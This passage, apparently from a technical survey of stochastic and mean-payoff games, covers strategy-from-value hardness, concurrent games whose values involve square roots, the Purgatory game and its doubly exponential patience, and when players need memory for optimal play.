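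Noise in the rewards no longer helps once games include chance, at least for Howard's policy iteration. Christ and Yannakakis constructed one-player games with chance on which this method takes at least 2^(Ω(n^c)) steps for some constant c > 0, even after small changes to the rewards. Linear programming solves these games in polynomial time, so the lower bound applies only to Howard's method.

### Finding strategies from values

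Value iteration gives the values of a game without chance, but Zwick and Paterson had to compute values many times to find optimal strategies. They asked whether finding optimal strategies is harder than finding values. Andersson and Miltersen later showed that it is not in simple stochastic games, where optimal strategies can be computed from the values in linear time. They left the question open for mean-payoff games. Mamino showed that knowing the values does not help find optimal strategies in mean-payoff games with chance, and in October 2026 Dorfman and Zwick proved the same for those without chance.

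Their proof supposes that someone has a fast method for a very restricted task, which is to find optimal strategies in games where every state is worth 0. They show how to use it to solve any game G without chance, with three constructions:

- From G they build a game in which every state has the highest value μ that occurs in G, without computing μ.
- From any game they build another on the same graph in which every value changes sign.
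- From two games, one with value μ in every state and one with value ν in every state, they build a third in which every state is worth (μ + ν)/2.

Applying the first construction to G, the second to the result, and the third to the two games this produces gives a game with value (μ − μ)/2 = 0 in every state. The supposed method therefore applies, even though μ is unknown. Dorfman and Zwick call it polynomially many times, removing parts of the game between calls, to find all the values of G and optimal strategies for both players.

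They also show that the task is just as hard when one player's optimal strategy is known and only the other's must be found. A best reply to the known strategy is easy to compute but need not be optimal, as in the two-state game of the first section.

The values of a mean-payoff game do not include the bias. Given the values and suitable biases, each player can choose moves by comparing values first and then reward plus bias. The values of a discounted game with small λ contain both, because each is the mean payoff plus λ times the bias plus smaller terms. Strategies are therefore easy to read off in discounted games and hard to read off from mean payoffs alone. For games without chance, the polynomial algorithm of November 2026 makes both tasks feasible.

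## Simultaneous moves and extremely small probabilities, 2005 to 2015

In a turn-based game, a list with one move per state is short enough to serve as a proof of what player 1 can secure. When both players move at once, the list must give probabilities for every state instead. In 2004 Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński claimed that short lists of this kind are enough to approximate the values of reachability games, which would put the approximation problem in NP ∩ coNP. Etessami and Yannakakis (2008), in *Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games*, reported a serious flaw in the 2004 argument. The argument relied on the fact that small changes to the probabilities of a discounted game change its value only slightly, but overlooked that the change in value can grow in proportion to 1/λ.

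Small errors matter because they accumulate. Suppose that at each stage play moves to "won" with probability p, moves to "lost" with probability q, and otherwise stays where it is. Player 1 eventually wins with probability p/(p + q), which is 1/2 if p and q are both one in a million. If p rises to two in a million, the chance of winning rises to 2/3.

### Values that solve quadratic equations

For any integer a > 1, Etessami and Yannakakis built a small reachability game whose value involves √a. In one version for a = 2, both players choose 1 or 2 at the same time.

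- If both choose 1, player 1 wins with probability 7/32, the players play another round with probability 2/32, and otherwise player 1 loses.
- If both choose 2, player 1 wins or loses with probability 1/2 each.
- If the choices differ, player 1 loses.

Let x be the value, and suppose player 1 chooses 1 with probability p. Player 1 wins with probability p(7 + 2x)/32 if player 2 chooses 1, and with probability (1 − p)/2 if player 2 chooses 2. The best p makes these equal, so p = 16/(23 + 2x) and

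4x² + 44x − 7 = 0.

The positive solution is x = 4√2 − 5.5, about 0.157, and the optimal probability is p = 12 − 8√2, about 0.686.

An expression with one square root is easy to compare with a threshold. For example, x is at least 0.15 exactly when 4√2 is at least 5.65, which is true because squaring both sides gives 32 and about 31.92. With several square roots, squaring still leaves some roots, and repeated squaring soon produces enormous expressions.

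The problem SQRT-SUM asks whether √a₁ + … + √aₙ is at least k, for given positive integers a₁, …, aₙ and k. It comes up in geometry, where comparing the lengths of two routes between points with integer coordinates means comparing sums of square roots. Solving it numerically may require computing the roots to many digits, because the sum can lie very close to k. For instance, √999,999 + √1,000,001 falls short of 2,000 by only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The problem would be in P if polynomially many digits were always enough, but whether it is even in NP has been open since the 1970s. Allender and colleagues showed that it is in PSPACE.

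Etessami and Yannakakis turned SQRT-SUM into a question about a single game by starting with a chance move into one of several small games. Take the question whether √2 + √7 is at least 4. The game above has the value 4√2 − 5.5, and a similar game for 7 has the value 4.5√7 − 11.75. If chance selects the first game with probability 9/17 and the second with probability 8/17, the two roots get the same weight, and the combined value is

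(36(√2 + √7) − 143.5)/17.

The game's value is at least 1/34 exactly when √2 + √7 is at least 4. The value is about 0.156, so both inequalities hold. The same construction works for any list of integers, so an algorithm for the threshold problem would also solve SQRT-SUM.

The hardness does not depend on long plays. *Beyond Optimality* (2026) points out that it holds even if play ends with probability 1 under every pair of strategies. In the game for √2, each round ends play with probability at least 15/16. The hardness concerns only exact comparison, and a few steps of value iteration approximate the value of the √2 game very well.

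With more states, even writing down the exact value becomes difficult. *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, 2012) shows that for any N and m, there is a discounted game with N states and m actions per player whose value solves a polynomial equation with integer coefficients of degree m^(N−1), but none of lower degree. With 11 states and two actions per player, the degree is 1,024.

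### Purgatory

Approximate values do not have this problem, and a proof of one could use rounded probabilities. But in 2009, Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen described a game in which the probabilities are too small to write out, in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*. Player 1, Dante, starts on the first of n terraces. On each terrace player 2, Lucifer, hides a penny and Dante guesses which side is up.

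- A correct guess takes Dante to the next terrace, or from the last terrace to Paradise, which pays 1 forever.
- A wrong guess of "heads" sends Dante back to the first terrace.
- A wrong guess of "tails" ends the game with payoff 0 forever.

With one terrace this is Everett's penny game with heads and tails exchanged. Every terrace has value 1, however many there are.

Let pᵢ be the probability that Dante makes the risky guess, "tails", on terrace i. With two terraces, Lucifer has four pure stationary strategies, and at least one of them is a best reply to each stationary strategy of Dante's.

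| Lucifer hides on terrace 1 | Lucifer hides on terrace 2 | Dante's chance of reaching Paradise |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) |
| Heads | Tails | (1 − p₁)p₂ / (p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂) |
| Tails | Heads | 1 − p₂ |
| Tails | Tails | 1 |

In the second row, Dante can reach Paradise only by guessing "tails" on terrace 2, and he risks losing on terrace 1 in every attempt. So p₁ must be much smaller than p₂, and p₂ must be small because of the third row. With p₁ = 1/100 and p₂ = 1/11, Dante wins with probability exactly 0.9 in the first two rows and more in the others.

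With three terraces, Dante can guarantee 0.9 with the probabilities 1/10,000, 1/101 and 1/11. Suppose Lucifer hides heads on the first terrace and tails on the other two. In each attempt Dante loses with probability 1/10,000 and wins with probability 9,999/10,000 × 1/101 × 1/11 = 9/10,000, so wins are nine times as likely as losses.

To guarantee winning with probability 1 − ε on n terraces, Dante can guess "tails" on the first terrace with probability ε to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹. Each additional terrace squares the probability of this guess. With seven terraces and ε = 0.1, the guess has probability 10⁻⁶⁴.

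Dante cannot do much better. Suppose Lucifer hides heads on terraces 1 to i and tails on all later ones. In each attempt Dante loses with probability at least pᵢ and wins with probability at most pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₙ. To win with probability at least 1 − ε, Dante needs

pᵢ ≤ ε/(1 − ε) × pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₙ.

On the last terrace pₙ can be at most ε. Hence pₙ₋₁ is at most ε²/(1 − ε), pₙ₋₂ is at most the square of that, and the bound squares again with each earlier terrace. For ε below 1/2, the patience of Dante's strategy is therefore at least

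((1 − ε)/ε²) to the power 2ⁿ⁻².

For three terraces and ε = 0.1, this gives 8,100, compared with 10,000 for the strategy above. Even to win with probability at least 1/1,024 on 20 terraces, any stationary strategy needs patience of at least 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

Hansen and colleagues prove similar bounds for strategies that use the full history, so remembering the past does not help much. In their riddle with seven terraces, if Dante guesses once a day and wants to win with probability at least 3/4, Lucifer can make Dante's expected stay in Purgatory at least 2 × 10²⁵ years. They suggest tossing a fair coin for each guess instead, which wins within a week with probability 1/128.

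### How bad patience can get

Doubly exponential patience is always enough for near-optimal play in a reachability game. Hansen and colleagues show that if the players have m ≥ 61 actions in total over all states, then for ε < 1/2 both have ε-optimal stationary strategies in which every positive probability is at least ε to the power 2^(42m). The lower bound on patience from Purgatory is also doubly exponential, but the two bounds are far apart in any particular game. With 16 terraces and 64 actions in total, the exponent is 2¹⁴ in the lower bound and 2²⁶⁸⁸ in the upper bound.

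Lucifer, by contrast, can play anything in Purgatory, because the value is 1 and so every strategy is optimal for him. This left open whether the player trying to avoid the target ever needs tiny probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues showed in 2015 that this player can need them, using a game they call the Purgatory Duel. Before each attempt, a fair coin decides which player climbs and which one hides, and player 2 wins if the attempts go on forever. Both players need doubly exponential patience to play this game near-optimally.

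These results explain why the method from turn-based games fails for both lower and upper bounds on the value. A strategy for player 1 could prove a lower bound and a strategy for player 2 an upper bound, but in the worst case both strategies take exponentially many digits to write out. Strategies in Purgatory do have short formulas, such as ε to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹, and later proofs use symbolic descriptions of this kind.

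The player who avoids the target needs less patience in games with few different values. Chatterjee and colleagues show that exponential patience is enough if the number of different values among the states is fixed. The threshold problem is then in coNP when player 1 is trying to reach the target. Even with a single undecided state, the player avoiding the target may need patience exponential in the number of actions. In an ordinary matrix game, by comparison, ε-optimal strategies need patience only logarithmic in the number of actions.

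### How small the discount rate must be

For the mean payoff, near-optimal strategies can require unbounded memory, as in the Big Match, so they are even harder to write down. Discounted games have optimal stationary strategies, so an alternative is to approximate the mean-payoff value by the discounted value for a small λ. However, λ may have to be extremely small, as in Purgatory.

Let vᵢ be the discounted value of terrace i, and set vₙ₊₁ = 1 for Paradise. The one-stage game on terrace i has entries vᵢ₊₁ and 0 for the risky guess, and v₁ and vᵢ₊₁ for the safe one. Solving it gives

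vᵢ = (1 − λ) vᵢ₊₁² / (2vᵢ₊₁ − v₁).

With one terrace, v₁ = 1 − √λ. With two terraces, v₁ = 1 − √(√λ + λ − λ√λ), which is about 1 − λ^(1/4) for small λ. The table gives v₁ for one, two and three terraces. The mean-payoff value is 1 in every case.

| Discount rate λ | One terrace | Two terraces | Three terraces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

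With n terraces, the distance from 1 shrinks like λ to the power 1/2ⁿ. An error of 0.1 therefore requires λ of about 10⁻¹²⁸ with seven terraces, and a λ with more than a million decimal places with 20. But in a turn-based game, polynomially many digits are always enough to write a sufficiently small λ, which is why the reduction from the mean payoff to discounting works there.

Long finite games have the same problem. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010), in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, study a version of Purgatory in which Lucifer hides a number from 1 to m. Dante loses if he guesses too high and starts again if he guesses too low. For even N, the game with N terraces and a time limit of fewer than 2^(m^(N/2)) stages has value at most 3/m^(N/2). With 20 terraces and two numbers, Dante's chance of winning within 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 stages is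 below 0.003, although with unlimited time he can win with probability as close to 1 as desired.

Value iteration computes exactly the values of these time-limited games, so it needs a doubly exponential number of rounds. Strategy improvement is not much faster. On seven terraces with two choices each, it gave the following estimates of the value:

| Iterations | Estimate of the value, which is 1 |
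|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.134 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.194 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.248 |

After the last of these, ordinary computer arithmetic was no longer precise enough to represent the strategies. Hansen and colleagues also prove a matching upper bound, showing that (1/ε)^(m^(O(N))) rounds are enough for both methods for every reachability game and every ε.

### Formulas over the real numbers

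The algorithms that give the best general upper bounds describe the value with a formula about real numbers and apply a procedure for deciding such formulas, so they never have to write strategies down.

In a reachability game, the values are the smallest nonnegative solution of the undiscounted Shapley equations. The value of a state is therefore below r exactly when some nonnegative solution assigns it less than r. Etessami and Yannakakis used this to reduce the threshold problem to the existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ, which is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem can be solved with polynomial memory, so the threshold problem is in PSPACE.

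For the mean payoff, Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger obtained the same bound in 2008 with a longer formula. The value is the limit of the discounted values, and polynomial conditions describe the discounted values and optimal strategies, as in Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem. So v(s) is at least α exactly when

for every ε > 0 there is a λ₀ > 0 such that for every λ between 0 and λ₀ there are values and strategies that satisfy the conditions at rate λ and give v_λ(s) ≥ α − ε.

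The formula switches three times between "for every" and "there is". Each switch makes a formula harder to decide, but polynomial memory is enough if the number of switches is fixed. In November 2026 Asadi and Chatterjee showed that the switches are unnecessary and also improved the bound for approximation.

Such formulas also show how small λ must be in the worst case. Hansen and colleagues start from a formula stating that, for all rates up to λ₀, the discounted values lie within a given error of the mean-payoff values. Eliminating every variable except λ₀ leaves polynomial conditions on λ₀ alone. As in Gurvich and Miltersen's argument for turn-based games, no condition can change between true and false in the interval from 0 to roughly the inverse of the largest coefficient. All of the conditions hold when λ₀ is close enough to 0, so they hold throughout that interval.

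The coefficients can have exponentially many digits, which makes the interval doubly exponentially small. If the numbers in a game with N states and m actions per player have at most τ digits, a sufficient rate has the form

λ = ε to the power τ·m^(O(N²)).

Purgatory shows that this kind of dependence on the number of states is unavoidable, although the exact exponents differ.

### Solving a game one state at a time

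In 2011, Hansen and co-authors presented an exact algorithm that takes polynomial time if the number of states is fixed. Earlier algorithms took exponential time even with a fixed number of states, because the number of actions could still grow.

The algorithm first handles recursive games. It picks one state and guesses its value v. It then removes the state, so that play stops with payoff v whenever it would have moved there, and solves the smaller game by the same method. The resulting values turn the one-stage game in the removed state into an ordinary matrix game, whose value is Ṽ(v). If the true value is positive, then for every v ≥ 0, Ṽ(v) is greater than v exactly when v is below the true value. The algorithm can therefore halve the range of possible values at each step by comparing Ṽ(v) with v.

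The game for √2 has only one undecided state, so its smaller game is empty and Ṽ(v) = (7 + 2v)/(46 + 4v).

| Guess v | Ṽ(v) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.167 | The value is below 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 0.160 | The value is below 1/4 |
| 1/8 | 0.156 | The value is above 1/8 |

Each further step fixes one more binary digit of 4√2 − 5.5.

With more states, the algorithm computes the values of the smaller game only approximately, and this may not show whether Ṽ(v) is above or below v. Hansen and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound on the distance between a value and a guess when the two are not equal. The algorithm uses enough digits to detect gaps of that size.

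The same bounds make it possible to find the exact value. Once an approximation is accurate enough, a method by Kannan, Lenstra and Lovász finds a polynomial that has the value as a root. The output is this polynomial and an interval that contains the value and no other root. For the game above, the output could be 4x² + 44x − 7 and the interval from 0 to 1.

The algorithm turns a mean-payoff game into a discounted game with the tiny λ from the last section, then solves it as a recursive game. If the number of states N is fixed, λ and all the other numbers have polynomially many digits. The running time is polynomial in the number of actions and the length of the input, but the exponent grows like N^(O(N²)). According to *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, Oliu-Barton later reduced this dependence on N to a polynomial in the number of pure stationary strategies, which is still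 exponential in N.

Hansen and colleagues also compute near-optimal stationary strategies for recursive games in polynomial time when the number of states is fixed. The exact values do not determine such strategies, so the algorithm chooses slightly lower values that the Shapley operator raises and solves the one-stage games with those, as in Everett's proof.

### When every state recurs

Extremely small probabilities matter in Purgatory because one unlucky guess ends the game. In games where play keeps returning to every state, any single event has only a temporary effect, so exponential patience is enough. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen proved in 2014 that some of these games also require it.

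To see why it is enough, suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most H. If rounding a strategy changes where play goes next, it lowers player 1's total reward by at most about H, because play can return to where it would have been within H stages on average. If such changes happen with probability at most δ per stage, the average reward falls by at most about δH. When H has polynomially many digits, a δ with polynomially many digits is therefore enough to keep the loss below ε.

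Short strategies make it possible to approximate a game's value by guessing a rounded strategy for each player and checking the guess. As in turn-based games, the checker computes the best reply to each strategy. Player 1's strategy gives a lower bound on the value, and player 2's gives an upper bound. If the bounds differ by at most ε, either one is within ε of the value. Approximating the value is therefore in FNP, the class of search problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The result also covers games in which play reaches a group of recurring states with probability 1, whatever the players do.

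Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen prove that a polynomial-time method for approximating these values, even just for recurring-state games in which the players move in turn, would also solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games is known. Value iteration takes at most exponentially many rounds on recurring-state games, compared with doubly exponentially many on Purgatory.

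Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen prove that the threshold problem is at least as hard as SQRT-SUM for games in which play is certain to reach a group of recurring states but does not have to start in one. In such a game, a chance move at the start can choose among several recurring-state games with irrational values, which makes the overall value a weighted sum of square roots, as in Etessami and Yannakakis's construction. The threshold problem for these games reduces to the existential theory of the reals, whereas the formula for general games alternates between existential and universal quantifiers.

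### Securing almost the highest reward

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, deciding whether player 1 can guarantee at least 1 − ε for every ε > 0 is much easier than answering the same question with 1 replaced by another threshold. Such guarantees matter, for example, when a reward of 1 means that a system worked correctly at that stage.

A variant of matching pennies in *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2014) shows what memory adds. If both players choose tails, player 1 receives 1 in every stage from then on. Otherwise play continues, and player 1 receives 1 for that stage if both chose heads and 0 if their choices differed.

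Player 1 can choose tails with probability ε at every stage. If player 2 always chooses heads, the average reward is 1 − ε. If player 2 always chooses tails, both players eventually choose tails at the same stage, and player 1 receives 1 from then on. This stationary strategy therefore guarantees 1 − ε, but no finite-memory strategy guarantees exactly 1. A Markov strategy can guarantee 1 by playing tails with probability 1/2ʲ at each stage of the jth phase, which lasts 2 to the power j² stages. Player 1 plays tails more and more rarely, so doing so does not lower the long-run average. If player 2 chooses tails in a fixed share of stages, the phases are long enough to make a match on tails certain.

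In *The Value 1 Problem Under Finite-memory Strategies for Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014), Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the states from which player 1 can guarantee a mean payoff of 1 − ε for every ε > 0 with finite memory. They prove that whenever finite memory is enough, a stationary strategy is enough too. The strategies can still need doubly exponential patience, since all the terraces of Purgatory are such states. This does not slow the algorithm, because it does not compute the strategies' probabilities.

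The answer depends only on which transitions have positive probability. For example, suppose a correct guess in Purgatory moves Dante up only half the time and otherwise sends Dante back to the first terrace. The value is still 1, and would be even if a correct guess moved Dante up only 1 percent of the time. Dante needs even smaller probabilities for the risky guesses, but the algorithm does the same work in both cases. For other thresholds, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can change the answer.

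Because of the restriction to finite memory, the algorithm answers "no" for some states of value 1. One such state appears in an example by Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen with four states, two of them absorbing. From that state, player 1 can guarantee 1 − ε for every ε > 0 with infinite memory, but no stationary strategy guarantees any positive payoff.

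## From one player to two: which payoffs need no memory, 2005 to 2026

In turn-based mean-payoff games, with or without chance, both players have optimal pure stationary strategies. Discounted games and parity games share this property, but for decades each payoff had its own proof. Gimbert and Zielonka (2005), in *Games where you can play optimally without any memory*, determined exactly which payoffs have the property in games without chance. They also proved that a payoff has it in two-player games if it has it in all one-player games.

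### Two reasons to remember the past

Suppose every move has a colour, such as a reward, and the payoff depends only on the infinite sequence of colours. Gimbert and Zielonka give two payoffs for which even a single player needs memory.

In one example, the payoff is the supremum of the running averages. Player 1 reaches a state after either four 0s or four 1s and then chooses how to continue:

| | Continue with 2, 0, 0, 0, … | Continue with 1, 1, 1, 1, … |
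|---|---|---|
| After 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2/5 | 1 |
| After 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6/5 | 1 |

A payoff is monotone if changing the past never reverses which of two sets of continuations is better. Precisely, let M and N be two sets of continuations that finite automata can describe. If, after some finite past, N contains a continuation strictly better than everything in M, then after every other finite past, each continuation in M has one in N that is at least as good.

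In the other example, player 1 gets 1 if the colours 0 and 1 both occur infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. In a state with two loops, one of each colour, player 1 must keep using both to get 1. A payoff is selective if mixing cycles in this way never helps. That is, if M and N are sets of cycles through a state and K is a set of ways to leave it, then a play that mixes cycles from M and N, and perhaps then leaves through K, is no better than the best play that uses only cycles from M, uses only cycles from N, or leaves through K at once.

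Gimbert and Zielonka proved that both players have optimal pure stationary strategies in every finite turn-based game without chance if and only if the payoff is monotone and selective under player 1's preference order and under player 2's, which is the reverse.

### Why one-player games are enough

If player 1 has an optimal pure stationary strategy in every one-player game with a given payoff, then the payoff is monotone for player 1. To see why, take a past x after which N is strictly better than M, and any other past y. Build a one-player game in which x and y are two paths into the same state, where player 1 chooses between M and N. An optimal pure stationary strategy must choose N to be optimal after x. It is also optimal after y, so N is at least as good as M there too. A similar construction shows that the payoff is selective. One-player games for player 2 give the reversed conditions,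 and the theorem then applies to all two-player games.

The one-player check is easy for the mean payoff. A lone player's optimal strategy is to go to the best reachable cycle and repeat it. This strategy is pure and stationary, so Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem follows.

The step from one player to two uses induction on the number of choices in the game. Take a state s where player 1 has several moves, and divide these moves into two groups. Keeping only the first group at s gives a smaller game G₁, and keeping only the second gives G₂. By induction, both players have optimal pure stationary strategies in each smaller game. Because the payoff is monotone, the comparison between G₁ and G₂ at s does not depend on how play reached s. Suppose G₁ is at least as good for player 1.

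Player 1 cannot gain by switching between the groups if player 2 remembers player 1's last move at s and plays the optimal strategy for the smaller game that contains that move. Each return to s then closes a cycle that belongs to one of the two games. Because the payoff is selective, mixing these cycles gives player 1 no more than G₁ does. Player 1's optimal strategy for G₁ is therefore optimal in the whole game.

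Player 2's merged strategy uses one bit of memory, but applying the same argument at one of player 2's states shows that player 2 has an optimal pure stationary strategy.

In the three-state game used to illustrate value iteration, staying in A creates cycles with an average payoff of 0, and crossing creates cycles with an average payoff of 1/2 if player 2 returns. Player 1 therefore gets at most 1/2 by mixing the two moves.

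### Finite memory need not transfer

Finite memory can be enough for a payoff in every one-player game but not in every two-player game. *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of such a payoff, where player 1 wins if the running total of the rewards tends to infinity or equals 0 infinitely often. In a game without chance, a lone player always has an optimal finite-memory strategy for this payoff.

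One two-player game has two states. In the first, player 2 can stay, which adds 1 to the total each time, or move to the second. In the second, player 1 can stay, which subtracts 1 each time, or move back. Player 1 wins by staying until the total is 0 and then moving back. If player 2 eventually stays in the first state forever, the total tends to infinity, and otherwise it returns to 0 infinitely often. No finite memory is enough for this strategy, because player 2 can make the total arbitrarily large before moving.

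In a one-player game, the size of the graph limits how many totals player 1 must tell apart, but a loop controlled by player 2 removes that limit. Pure stationary strategies avoid this problem because two histories that call for different moves are enough to make them fail, and a one-player game can contain both as paths into the same state.

Bouyer and colleagues proved that if a single finite machine that reads the colours provides enough memory for both players in every one-player game, it also does so in every two-player game. Such a machine exists for combinations of several parity conditions.

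In the example with running totals, once chance is involved, player 1 needs unbounded memory even without an opponent, as Dantam and Mayr (2026) show in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*. Coin tosses can decide how many times player 1 receives a reward of 1, and player 1 must then subtract exactly that total.

### Chance and shuffled plays

Gimbert and Zielonka extended their transfer theorem to games with chance in 2009. If both players have optimal pure stationary strategies in every Markov decision process with a given payoff, they also have them in every turn-based game with chance and that payoff. Checking every Markov decision process can be difficult. *Submixing and Shift-Invariant Stochastic Games* (Gimbert and Kelmendi, 2014) gives two conditions on the payoff alone.

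A payoff f is shift-invariant if deleting a finite beginning never changes it, so f(pu) = f(u) for every finite sequence p and infinite sequence u. To shuffle two infinite sequences u and v, cut each into finite blocks and alternate them, as in w = u₁v₁u₂v₂u₃v₃… The payoff is submixing if every such shuffle satisfies

f(w) ≤ max{ f(u), f(v) }.

If the payoff f is shift-invariant and submixing, player 1 has an optimal pure stationary strategy in every finite turn-based game with chance. The same holds for player 2 if f is shift-invariant and inverse-submixing, meaning that f(w) ≥ min{ f(u), f(v) } for every shuffle w of u and v.

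The mean payoff is shift-invariant because finitely many rewards have no effect on a long-run average. Now define it with the limit superior, and let w be a shuffle of u and v. If the first n rewards of w contain i rewards from u and j from v, then

average of w over n = (i/n) · average of u over i + (j/n) · average of v over j.

For large n, both i and j are large, so neither average on the right exceeds the larger of f(u) and f(v) by more than ε. The same is then true of their weighted average, so the payoff is submixing.

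With the limit inferior, the mean payoff is not submixing. Let u be the sequence of 0s and 1s from the first section whose running average keeps swinging, and let v be the same sequence with 0 and 1 exchanged. The running averages of u and v both have limit inferior 1/3, but alternating rewards from the two sequences gives an average of 1/2. This version of the mean payoff is inverse-submixing, however, because changing the sign of every reward turns a limit inferior into a limit superior.

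Together, the two versions give optimal pure stationary strategies for both players. If player 1 uses the strategy that is optimal for the limit superior, player 2 has a pure stationary best reply for the limit inferior. With both strategies fixed, the average converges with probability 1, so the two payoffs are equal and player 1 gets at least the limit-superior value. Player 1's strategy is therefore optimal for both versions, and exchanging the players gives the same result for player 2.

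The proof of Gimbert and Kelmendi's theorem again splits the game at a state s. Player 2 records the parts of the play in G₁ and G₂ separately and follows a near-optimal strategy in each. If play switches between the two games forever, the submixing condition bounds the payoff. If play eventually stays in one game, player 2's strategy there must still be near-optimal from that point on. An ordinary ε-optimal strategy may not be, because it need not exploit player 1's mistakes. Player 2 therefore restarts its strategy, ignoring the earlier play, whenever doing so would gain more than a fixed amount. With probability 1 this happens only finitely often, because the payoff is bounded.

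These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the discounted payoff is not shift-invariant.

Player 2 may also need infinite memory when the payoff is submixing. In one of Gimbert and Kelmendi's examples, the payoff is −1 if the colours a and b both occur infinitely often and the runs of a between successive b's grow without limit, and 0 otherwise. When player 2 is the only player, they must choose b more and more rarely to get −1, which is impossible with finite memory.

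### What the second player costs

Gimbert and Kelmendi also proved that, when the payoff is shift-invariant and submixing, player 2 has optimal finite-memory strategies in every two-player game if player 2 has them in every game that player 2 controls alone. For inverse-submixing payoffs, the theorem applies to player 1.

Merging strategies with m₁ and m₂ memory states takes up to 2·m₁·m₂ states, and repeated splitting gives a doubly exponential bound on memory. If stationary strategies suffice for a single player, the bound is only exponential. Gimbert and Kelmendi remarked that no extra memory is needed in that case, because of the earlier transfer theorem. Dantam and Mayr showed in 2026 that this remark is true for pure stationary strategies but not for randomised ones.

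In their example, every reward is a list of 2k numbers, and player 1 wins if the long-run average of each number is positive. In each round, player 2 makes k choices between two options. Option one of choice i adds 1 to one number and subtracts 1 from another, and option two does the opposite. Player 1 then makes k choices of the same kind and can exactly cancel the effects of player 2's choices. Each round also adds 2⁻²ᵏ to every number, so player 1 wins by always cancelling.

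This requires remembering which of 2ᵏ patterns player 2 chose. With fewer than 2ᵏ memory states, player 1 cannot win with probability 1, even with randomisation and memory hidden from player 2. Player 2 can pick a pattern at random at the start and repeat it forever, and for at least one pattern player 1 answers wrongly so often that the average of some number is negative. Without an opponent, player 1 needs only a randomised stationary strategy for this payoff, even in games with chance.

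### A positive average and a parity condition

Mean-payoff-parity games model systems that must work correctly forever and also perform well on average. Player 1 wins if the mean payoff is positive and the play satisfies the parity condition, which requires the highest priority that occurs infinitely often to be even.

Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić (2018), in *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff parity games*, use a small game to show why player 1 needs memory. A version with larger numbers shows how much memory is needed. From a middle state, player 1 can go left and back, which visits the required even priority but gives a payoff of −1,000,000, or go right and back, which gives a payoff of 1. To satisfy the parity condition with a positive mean payoff, player 1 must go left infinitely often but go right more than a million times as often.

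A pure strategy has to count the trips to the right, so it needs more than a million memory states, a number that grows exponentially with the number of digits in the cost. A randomised stationary strategy that goes left with probability one in two million visits the even priority infinitely often with probability 1 and earns about 1/2 per trip.

Dantam and Mayr proved that when player 1 plays alone, even with chance moves, it needs no memory if it can randomise. With probability 1, play eventually stays in a group of states that player 1 can keep it in. In a winning group, the highest priority is even and a positive average is possible. There, player 1 follows a strategy with a positive average but gives every move inside the group a small positive probability, so play keeps visiting the highest priority. Outside the winning groups, a pure stationary strategy maximises the probability of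 reaching one. In the worst case, pure strategies need exponential memory for the same task.

The strict inequality matters because if player 1 only needs a mean payoff of at least 0, they may need infinite memory even without an opponent. For example, suppose each visit to the required priority gives a payoff of −1 and waiting gives 0. Player 1 can visit it at stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, for a mean payoff of 0. Visiting at any fixed positive rate would make the mean payoff negative.

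With two players, randomised strategies for a positive average need at most as many memory states as there are different even priorities, and sometimes they need that many. Dantam and Mayr's lower-bound game has two even priorities. In each round, player 2 picks 2 or 4, and then player 1 picks 1 or 3. Play visits states with the chosen priorities, and the total reward for the round is 2 plus player 1's number minus player 2's number.

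| | Player 2 always picks 2 | Player 2 always picks 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 always picks 1 | Reward 1, highest priority 2: player 1 wins | Reward −1, highest priority 4: player 1 loses |
| Player 1 always picks 3 | Reward 3, highest priority 3: player 1 loses | Reward 1, highest priority 4: player 1 wins |

Player 1 wins by always picking the number just below player 2's, which takes two memory states. Player 2 can beat any stationary strategy with probability 1. If player 1 picks 3 with positive probability, player 2 wins by always picking 2, because the highest recurring priority is then 3. If player 1 never picks 3, player 2 wins by always picking 4, because the average is then negative.

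If a coin toss replaces player 2, player 1 can pick 3 every time. Priority 4 then recurs with probability 1, and the average reward is 2 per round. With n even priorities, a strategy with fewer than n memory states cannot guarantee any positive probability of winning.

The matching upper bound uses induction on the highest priority. If it is odd, player 1 must eventually avoid it, and this takes no extra memory. If it is even, player 1 needs one more memory state, to alternate between two phases:

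1. Play mostly for a high average, with rare attempts to reach the highest priority. At each stage, end this phase with a tiny probability, unless play is in a state from which player 1 can reach that priority with positive probability.
2. Follow a winning strategy for the part of the game from which player 1 cannot reach the highest priority. If play leaves this part, return to the first phase.

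Because the probability of ending the first phase is tiny, that phase lasts long enough, on average, for its gains to outweigh any losses in the second, without player 1 having to count steps. It is not known whether player 1 can manage with as little memory if the moves are random but the changes of memory state are not. For pure strategies, the known upper bound on memory is doubly exponential.

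Player 2 needs no memory or randomness in these games, because the payoff is inverse-submixing. For games without chance, Daviaud and colleagues used these strategies to decide who wins in pseudo-quasipolynomial time, meaning quasipolynomial in the size of the graph and polynomial in the size of the rewards. Earlier algorithms took time exponential in the number of priorities.

### From no memory to infinite memory

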